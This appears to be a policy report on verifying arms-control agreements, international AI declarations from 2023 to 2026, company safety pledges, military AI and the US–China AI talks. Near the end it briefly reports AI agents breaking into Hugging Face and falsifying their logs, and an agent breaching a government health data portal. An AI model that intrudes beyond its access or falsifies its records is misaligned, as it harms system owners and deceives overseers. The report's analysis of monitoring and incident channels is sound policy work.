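The left side is the expected loss, since the rival learns of the cheating either through monitoring or when the finished weapon appears. The right side is the expected gain minus the cost. With invented values of 20 for *S*, 100 for *G* and 2 for *k*, and a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the watching state must detect at least a third of unfinished efforts. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the state must detect about 88 per cent of them. Weapons that a country can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

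The second condition limits how thorough inspection can be. As inspectors see more, they learn about other weapons, weak defences and the location of targets. Beyond some point, their government would do better to exploit this knowledge than to keep the agreement. If that point comes when inspection can detect 60 per cent of secret efforts, the two states could agree to limit the slower weapon in the example but not the faster one.

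Sometimes a state can watch its rival well enough with satellites or spies and needs no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman think better satellites explain why the superpowers agreed on SALT I after failing to agree on a freeze in 1964. They explain the naval treaties the same way, since battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. Limits on air and land forces would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them in the early 1930s. One reason was that its stocks of war material were so low that inspection would have shown France how little a British promise of help was worth.

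In their most striking case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security and the concealment of weapons. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

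The INF talks show how the design of an inspection can help states accept it. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". It later realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. In the second round it asked for permanent access to only one production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

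That last detail also counts against the theory. The risk from inspection fell partly because new leaders judged it differently, so the drop may have resulted from the political change that produced the treaty. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role, arguing in her 2026 book, as described in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

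The model also predicts an agreement whenever a state can monitor its rival well enough from outside, but Khrushchev's refusal of an atmospheric test ban in 1959 does not fit. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the simpler point that both sides must be open to a deal before verification matters. In the naval case, Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman's view that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, so outside monitoring was poorer than governments believed.

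Coe and Vaynman say the arms races they examined account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it does not show that the need for secrecy caused that share of the spending. Coe and Vaynman do make a strong case that a government may refuse inspection even when it has nothing illegal to hide.

### What checking an AI agreement would take

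A limit on AI could easily be shallow. If two governments capped the computing power used to train a model at a level no company planned to reach, both would comply and nothing would change. A lower cap would be deeper, but it would also increase the incentive to cheat.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a very deep agreement in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what outside analysts think OpenAI's GPT-4 needed in 2023. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the cap. A secret cluster of 1,000 would need about a month. In Coe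 and Vaynman's terms, a model trained beyond the cap is a weapon that a country can build quickly, so monitoring would have to be very good.

Inspections are also likely to be limited, because inspectors who could see everything the chips were doing could steal a great deal. A large data centre may hold a company's most valuable software, its customers' data and sometimes government work, all on the same machines.

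Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the prospects for controlling a technology with civilian uses depend on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and how widely the technology has spread through the economy. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would be easier to control on both counts because it would stand apart from ordinary applications. That might be true of a secret government laboratory, but it is much less convincing for the companies that now lead the field, which train their most advanced models to sell them.

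Most proposals therefore try to check the chips without looking at the software. Baker suggested in 2023 that devices built into advanced chips might record enough to show whether an owner had broken a rule on training, while keeping the model secret. This is the same idea as the sensor at the missile plant. Inspectors would still have to visit to confirm that the chips were where the owner said and that nobody had tampered with them. Baker estimated that the visits would cost at most about as much as the inspections countries already accept for nuclear energy.

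In July 2025 Baker and four co-authors published a fuller plan through RAND, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The methods that rely on people may be more useful than they sound, since it took a defector to expose Biopreparat. But Baker's team warned that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to break them.

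Nobody has shown that a monitoring device can withstand tampering by a government that owns the chip and has years to take it apart, or that inspectors could reliably find a hidden data centre, especially one built with chips sold before the tracking began. Nuclear inspectors had this trouble in Iraq, where they concentrated on declared sites and missed a programme that came close to producing a bomb. The parties would also have to keep lowering any cap on computing power as training became more efficient.

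Better devices for detecting violations would not determine how states respond to them. American officials suspected the Soviet germ programme for a decade before they had good evidence, and they had good evidence against the Russian missile for years without getting Russia to give it up. With AI, a response could also come too late, because a company could finish a forbidden training run in less time than diplomats usually take to arrange a meeting about it.

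Baker recommends starting with a small, incomplete inspection system, since the strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of the long-range missiles that mattered more. The equivalent for AI might be a trial in each country at one ordinary commercial data centre that holds no secrets worth stealing. The trial would not restrain either country, but engineers from both sides could test the inspection equipment by trying to fool it.

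## AI summits, declarations and conventions since 2023

Governments have agreed on about a dozen multilateral texts on AI since 2023. Only one, a Council of Europe convention, is a treaty, and most of the others are declarations. The verbs in a declaration are the quickest guide to what it obliges governments to do. "Shall" creates a duty, "should" only gives advice, and "takes note" requires no further action.

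### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government in 2023, the main verb is "resolve". The signatories resolve to work together, intensify their cooperation, support a research network and keep up a global dialogue. They "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to monitor harmful capabilities. The only date given is for a meeting they hope to hold in 2024, and the declaration has no provision for verification.

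The declaration is more interesting for the risk it identified. Its signatories agreed in writing that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. This was cheap talk, but it concerned a danger they all shared.

A smaller group at Bletchley, without China, also discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten governments, the EU and the leading developers "recognised the importance" of working together on it. Four developers had agreed to let the new British AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the promised access by late April 2024.

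In May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU met, partly online, for a second summit in Seoul. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), they "affirm" their "common dedication" to cooperation. In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), they "affirm the importance" of coordinating safety research.

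Ministers from 27 nations went further the next day. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. This was the only real task the governments set themselves in Seoul. They missed the deadline, and the statement from the French summit contains no thresholds.

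The French government renamed its summit the AI Action Summit and changed its purpose, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. In February 2025, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed a statement that the summit had "highlighted the importance" of a diverse AI ecosystem, according to Business Standard. EU officials classified the statement as a non-binding instrument ("NBI") in the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

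The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. In his speech there, Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the American refusal correctly signalled that Washington had lost interest in AI safety summits.

A year later the same American administration endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, as did China, Russia and Iran. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91.

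The New Delhi declaration was easy to sign. It gives nobody a duty or a deadline, so there is no compliance to check. In the copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the participants "take note" six times and the word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "safety" and "risk" never appear.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Companies made the most demanding promise of the Seoul summit. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies. They "undertake" to develop their most advanced models responsibly and to publish a safety framework by the French summit. Each framework must set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable. If a company cannot keep a model's risks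 below those thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This is much more precise than anything the governments promised. But the companies choose their own thresholds, and they need only explain "how, if at all," outsiders help check whether they follow their frameworks. The British and South Korean governments announced the promises but have no power under the text to penalise a company that breaks them.

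METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows that ten of the sixteen had published a framework by early 2025, counting a draft from xAI. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on devices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the same ten in December 2025, plus Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original sixteen.

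Publishing a framework was only part of the promise. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil every component. It gave six of them an F, and the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The criteria come from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules, so the scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul text. A fairer comparison is with the companies' competitors, since a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent.

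The study also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a company has broken its word. Some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation, although the Seoul text requires them to publish their reasons for any change.

The promise to pause has fared worst. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger points. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its grades are the opinions of seven reviewers, but anyone can check this finding by comparing the companies' old and new frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that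 the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

The companies did somewhat better on an earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored them on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 52 per cent, but only 17 per cent for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Companies may protect their weights better than they are willing to disclose, so the low score partly reflects secrecy.

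### Military AI

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series it created with South Korea. On the last day the United States issued its own Political Declaration. According to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), American officials wanted the declaration to be far more detailed than the summit's text.

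The declaration is phrased as advice. In the version reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, "States should take appropriate measures" to ensure that their militaries develop and use AI responsibly. It sets no deadline and names no inspector. The United States had to do little to follow it, because the Pentagon had updated its own directive on autonomous weapons a few weeks before. The first version advised states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that clause before other governments endorsed the declaration that November.

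By March 2024 the declaration had 54 endorsers. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) describes a two-day meeting at which the endorsers planned three working groups. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that a second conference was to follow in 2025. The effort seems to have lapsed after the change of administration in Washington. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, the Council on Foreign Relations refers to the effort's training and advice for other countries as work "previously done" and suggests that REAIM take over some of it.

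REAIM has lost support too. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, traces the decline. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's "Call to Action". More than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. Just Security, an American online forum, attributes this mainly to a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. Two months later Xi affirmed much the same principle to Biden in Lima, so China may have objected to the wording or the venue.

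Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. The government's press release, *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), presented it as a triumph of Spanish leadership. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the outcome document there, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45, including the nuclear powers Britain, France and Pakistan, but not the United States or China.

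The document they refused, *REAIM Pathways to Action*, would have required almost nothing of them. In the text published by the Spanish Foreign Ministry, the signatories "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to take steps such as testing their systems, keeping records and considering arrangements for crisis communication. The text does not mention nuclear weapons.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports a Chinese expert's view that the United States wanted to avoid constraints while posing as a responsible user of AI, whereas China had principled doubts about vague wording and about rules that favour the countries already ahead. The expert judges the two governments by different standards. China also avoided constraints by staying out, and a country that finds a text too vague can propose clearer wording.

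### The convention and the UN bodies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU. Each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harm by AI systems, and must report on them within two years of joining. A conference of the parties receives the reports but cannot impose fines.

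The convention's duties are weaker than they sound. A government can comply by maintaining laws it already has, so the convention requires little change from EU members, which already have the EU's AI Act. For private companies, a government may choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it had not entered into force by the end of 2025.

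In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who must produce a report each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the Dialogue's first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The resolution gives duties to the experts and the UN Secretary-General, but governments need only attend and take part in discussions. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against the appointments.

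### The texts by the six marks

For a text with many signatories, the third mark concerns what its sponsors and signatories did once others had agreed to it.

| Text | Cost | Precision | Response to acceptance | Checkability | Machinery | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Very low | Low | Next summit held on time | Very weak | Expert report | Report published |
| Seoul, governments, 2024 | Low | One task, one deadline | Deadline missed | Partial | Network of institutes | Joint tests |
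| Seoul, companies, 2024 | High if they had to stop | Fairly high | Ten of sixteen published | Partial | None shared | Pause pledges weakened |
| Paris, 2025 | Very low | Low | US and Britain declined | Very weak | Minor initiatives | Little visible |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | None | Nearly everyone signed | None | Voluntary platforms | Too early to judge |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Low for Washington | Ten general measures | One meeting, then a lapse | Very weak | Three working groups, lapsed | US policy moved away |
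| REAIM, 2023–2026 | Low | Low | Support fell | Very weak | No permanent body | UN resolutions |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | Moderate | Moderate | Slow ratification | Reports by governments | Conference of parties | Not in force by end of 2025 |
| UN panel and Dialogue, 2025 | Low | Exact on procedure | US opposed the panel's members | Reports are public | 40 experts | Too early to judge |

More governments tend to endorse the texts that require less of them. The New Delhi declaration has about twice as many endorsers as the A Coruña document, and the convention, the only text with legal duties, began with ten signatories. But vague wording does not guarantee support, since the United States and China both declined to endorse the A Coruña document. An insincere signatory would lose little by signing any of the texts, except for the clause in which companies promise to stop, and four of the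 leading companies have retreated from that.

### Which changes the agreements caused

The clearest product of the summits is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. RUSI credits the Bletchley summit with setting up the panel that writes it. The panel presented an interim version in Seoul. Without the summits, academics would still have reviewed the subject, but probably not with experts nominated by both the US and Chinese governments.

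The safety institutes are a more doubtful case. Britain's grew out of a government taskforce that had started work months before Bletchley, and the United States announced its own during the summit. The summit probably sped up both governments, but it did not prevent later changes to the institutes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both kept testing models, but with more emphasis on national security and less on the broader harms their founders had discussed.

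The Seoul statement of intent more plausibly led to the network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have since run several joint tests. In the first, they examined a Meta model and compared their results. They later tested models in several languages, as well as AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The tests don't limit anyone's AI, and China is not a member of the network, but the tests give officials from different countries practice in checking the same system, which they would need for any treaty with verification.

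The clearest evidence that the Seoul company commitments had an effect is when companies published their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so the commitments did not prompt those. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published theirs in early February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. Some of them would no doubt have written a framework eventually, but the timing is hard to explain without the commitments.

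It is much harder to find a state that changed its military policy because of these texts. The American directive on autonomous weapons came before the Political Declaration, and American policy has since moved the other way. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a January 2026 Pentagon memo that calls for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. REAIM's main traceable effect is diplomatic. The Netherlands and South Korea used its ideas in two UN resolutions, which led to three days of informal talks planned for Geneva in June 2026.

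### Do soft texts become hard ones?

Defenders of the summits reply that binding rules usually start as voluntary ones, and that critics are judging the process too early. Their best example is safety frameworks, which a few companies began publishing in 2023 and which became an international norm in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues describe how two jurisdictions then wrote the practice into their rules. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give regulators a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it.

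This success is limited because European governments had agreed on the main lines of the AI Act before the Seoul summit, so some regulation of these companies was coming anyway. The voluntary stage supplied a document for regulators to ask for. California's penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks, since they would then have fewer commitments to violate.

Non-binding texts on human control over nuclear weapons did not lead to a binding commitment. The clause was in the first American draft of 2023 and in the Seoul blueprint of 2024, and in September 2025 a commission of experts set up by REAIM recommended a legally binding agreement on it. The A Coruña document left the subject out. RSIS thinks this was predictable, because nuclear powers do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals, and all of them either opposed a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear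 risk or abstained. The A Coruña summit ended without a decision on whether to hold a fourth.

The difference between the two cases is probably who had to be bound. The EU and California could impose the frameworks on companies that wanted to do business there, without a rival's consent. A rule on nuclear weapons would have bound governments, and none of them could make the others accept it. So far the summits' non-binding texts have become binding only through domestic and European law. Such laws are useful for controlling companies, but they are weak evidence that a declaration signed by the United States and China will become a treaty between them.

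## The US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. By early December 2026, the two governments had produced a statement on nuclear weapons, an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents, and an understanding on military AI that only the American side had announced. Some of these deserve much more confidence than others, though critics tend to judge them together.

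### From Geneva to Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold the Geneva talks when they met in California in November 2023. Two technology specialists, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American delegation. The Americans had come to discuss what advanced AI systems might do, but Yang Tao, who led the Chinese delegation, was a diplomat who managed relations with the United States as head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

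The delegations met for one day, 14 May, and issued no joint statement. The White House said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. That August the two governments agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time, but they had not held it when Biden left office.

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their readouts. Analysts at the Brookings Institution read the statement as parallel self-restraint, in which each government limits its own forces for its own reasons and can keep its word without having to check on the other.

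This is probably right, and it explains why the two countries could make the statement without any verification. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. A leader who let a machine start a nuclear war would also give up his own power and endanger everyone, so neither president sacrificed much by agreeing. The Chinese leader's endorsement of the principle was newer.

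The statement does not cover a more likely danger. Warning software could misclassify a satellite launch as an attack, leaving a president five minutes to respond. The president would still control the decision, as the statement requires, but everything he knew about the attack would have come from the software.

### The talks move to the trade negotiators

The next official session came twenty-eight months after Geneva. Trump and Xi revived the idea of official talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, where they also agreed to set up a Board of Trade. The session took place on the weekend of 19–20 September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman calling it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, a description that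 excludes the Geneva talks.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session, according to udn. They are far more senior than the officials who went to Geneva, and both can commit their governments. But they also negotiate over tariffs and farm exports, so either could trade a concession on AI for something unrelated. R Street's objection that the Treasury might sign technical rules it did not understand also applies.

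The official descriptions of the session reveal almost nothing about how well it went, because officials routinely use the same wording for other meetings. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the September exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) shows that China's commerce ministry used the same three adjectives for talks on farm products in November.

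American officials announced plans for an incident channel before the two presidents met in Washington on 24 September. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the fact sheet included both the dialogue and the incident channel. China's foreign ministry then published its own list of much the same commitments. Neither government has published a signed text.

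### Shenzhen and Bessent's claim

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-partisan group that promotes contact between the two countries. Lianhe Zaobao's *贝森特：美中在AI合作与竞争中须清醒认识彼此分歧* reports him as saying that the new dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and that nobody should have illusions about their differences. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him on a more specific aim, to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

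Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the two leaders' positions that day as contrasting, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

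The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had reached an agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reproduces his words, which contain three different versions of it:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
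- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved.

The first version could require a person to approve every shot fired by an automatic air-defence gun. The third requires hardly anything, since no government starts a large operation without someone ordering it. An army could comply with the third while letting thousands of drones choose their own targets, if a general had approved the operation that morning. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, rightly asks whether a commander must confirm each strike or only the operation as a whole, which the Trump administration has not answered.

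The definition matters because both countries' armed forces want to act faster than their opponents. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions. He warned that unless someone defined which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations and be only nominally in charge.

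China's readout does not confirm Bessent's claim. Centrum.cz found that the foreign ministry's account named no limits on military systems. It is unclear whether Chinese officials have since confirmed the understanding.

Xi may have agreed in private and preferred not to publish a promise about his own army. Or Bessent may have made Xi's general remark about human control more specific than Xi intended. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because Beijing published the narrower statement from Lima, which covered an even more sensitive subject.

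American accounts have also overstated Xi's agreement before, on a minor point. On 20 November Trump told reporters that Xi liked the term "super intelligence", which the White House had presented in September as agreed. According to Reuters, Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen still uses "AI".

At the same press conference, Trump announced more broadly that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". In *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), KJZZ found no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. According to Frudd's Epoch Times report *Bessent* (2026), Trump had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The White House did not answer the newspaper's request for further comment on the agreement.

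### What is still missing

It is unclear whether the AI session due in November took place. On 24 November, Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described it as due that month. Only Udn gave the date as the 27th. The governments might count the conversation in Shenzhen as this session, since VOA had reported that the round was expected during or around that summit. Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

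The Board of Trade is a useful comparison because the two presidents agreed to it at the same summit in May. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the results the next day. These governments can publicise a meeting quickly when they want to. They might handle AI more quietly because it touches on security, so a lack of news is only weak evidence that the session failed.

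Nobody has said publicly who will staff the incident channel. Two days before the presidents met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted this gap and the lack of any procedure for what follows an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the job would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. Trade officials running the channel might pass a message on promptly but be unable to judge whether it made sense.

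The term "incident" has no public definition either. Triolo expects one trigger for a warning to be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese ministry's website without damaging anything, Washington would have to warn Beijing under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's.

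Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly about anything affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons. A government that has launched an attack will not use the channel to announce it, so after an attack the channel mainly lets the victim demand an explanation.

The Crawford–Sobel model of accident warnings helps to show which messages would be believable. In the earlier example, the sender wanted its rival to respond more strongly than the danger justified. A government whose own company has caused an accident will more likely want a weaker response, because it fears blame or retaliation. Reversing the bias of 0.05 reverses the ranges:

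| Word | Danger | Receiver's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.533 | 0.267 |
| Medium | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.700 |
| High | 0.867 to 1 | 0.933 |

An admission of disaster is now precise and credible. But "low" covers more than half the scale, so a government that wants to reassure its rival about a trivial accident cannot show that it wasn't a fairly serious one. This is a problem because reassurance may be the channel's main purpose. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche asked how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

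An attacker would also claim that the incident was an accident, so the claim needs evidence. The government could hand over the agents' logs, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face reportedly falsified theirs to hide what they had done. Engineers on both sides would need to agree beforehand on which records to keep and how to protect them from tampering. This work would make the channel much more useful, but neither government has announced starting it.

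### What each government stands to gain

Both governments have reason to worry about accidents. Besides the Hugging Face attack, there is Australia's report that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. A similar incident at a Chinese hospital or an American power company could be mistaken for an act of war. The incident channel fits this worry well, since a government that didn't fear accidents would have little use for one.

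American and Chinese policy documents had shown some common concerns even before these incidents. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues*, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 documents from the two countries' governments and companies, reading them in the original languages. They found strong or moderate overlap in the risks described and the ways of governing AI recommended on several subjects, including the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms.

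These are sensible subjects to begin with, but the method compares only what institutions write. In the 1980s Washington and Moscow both wrote that they wanted "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Two governments can likewise agree that AI should be transparent while disagreeing about who gets to inspect it. Overlap between their documents is a reason to hold talks, but not evidence of what either government would accept.

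Each side may also want leverage. Bessent told CNBC that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead", and Chan thinks Trump's confidence in this lead gives him more freedom to approve AI talks. A dialogue could help Washington learn how advanced Chinese systems are. Beijing gains from holding the dialogue within the trade talks, where it can also raise American export controls. China has not publicly made relief from the controls a condition for setting up the channel.

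Trump has several electoral reasons to discuss AI safety. KJZZ reported that midterm voters in both parties had opposed unlimited growth in data centres, and that technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. He can tell worried voters that he is working on guardrails with Xi while telling the industry that he opposes regulation. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, suggested that a deal on farm trade could help Trump in agricultural states. An AI dialogue that keeps relations friendly may help him secure that deal.

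Outsiders can see less of Chinese domestic politics, but there are signs that important advisers do not want AI development to slow down. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered most. He was responding to essays that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman published on 30 November, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, preferred to copy civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reporting. Triolo thinks both countries need to make incident reporting compulsory at home before a channel can work.

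The two governments also want other countries to regard them as responsible. In his New York speech, quoted by The Straits Times, Bessent said they needed to show others that rivals can compete and still lead responsibly. Xi said in Shenzhen that the international community had welcomed the new relationship. Both men were openly addressing an audience, but they could still have meant what they said about risk.

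The evidence does not support a confident ranking of the motives. The fear of accidents probably best explains the content of the incident channel. The wish for applause better explains its timing, since officials announced the channel before the September summit and the White House could then list it among the results. Bessent also counted the military understanding among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, in a week when an NPR report carried by KJZZ found few tangible results.

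### Chip rules and ship captains

The chip rule that the US Commerce Department issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting also covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Treasury, which runs the AI dialogue, was therefore also tightening the restrictions that China most resents.

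Neither government had promised to compete less, and a country that denies its rival chips can still warn it about a runaway program, so the rule does not prove that the talks are empty, though some critics will say it does. It does make any larger American promise of restraint less credible, because a government that says it must stay ahead, and acts accordingly, is unlikely to accept limits that would let China catch up. Trump said that week that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would be content to sell none.

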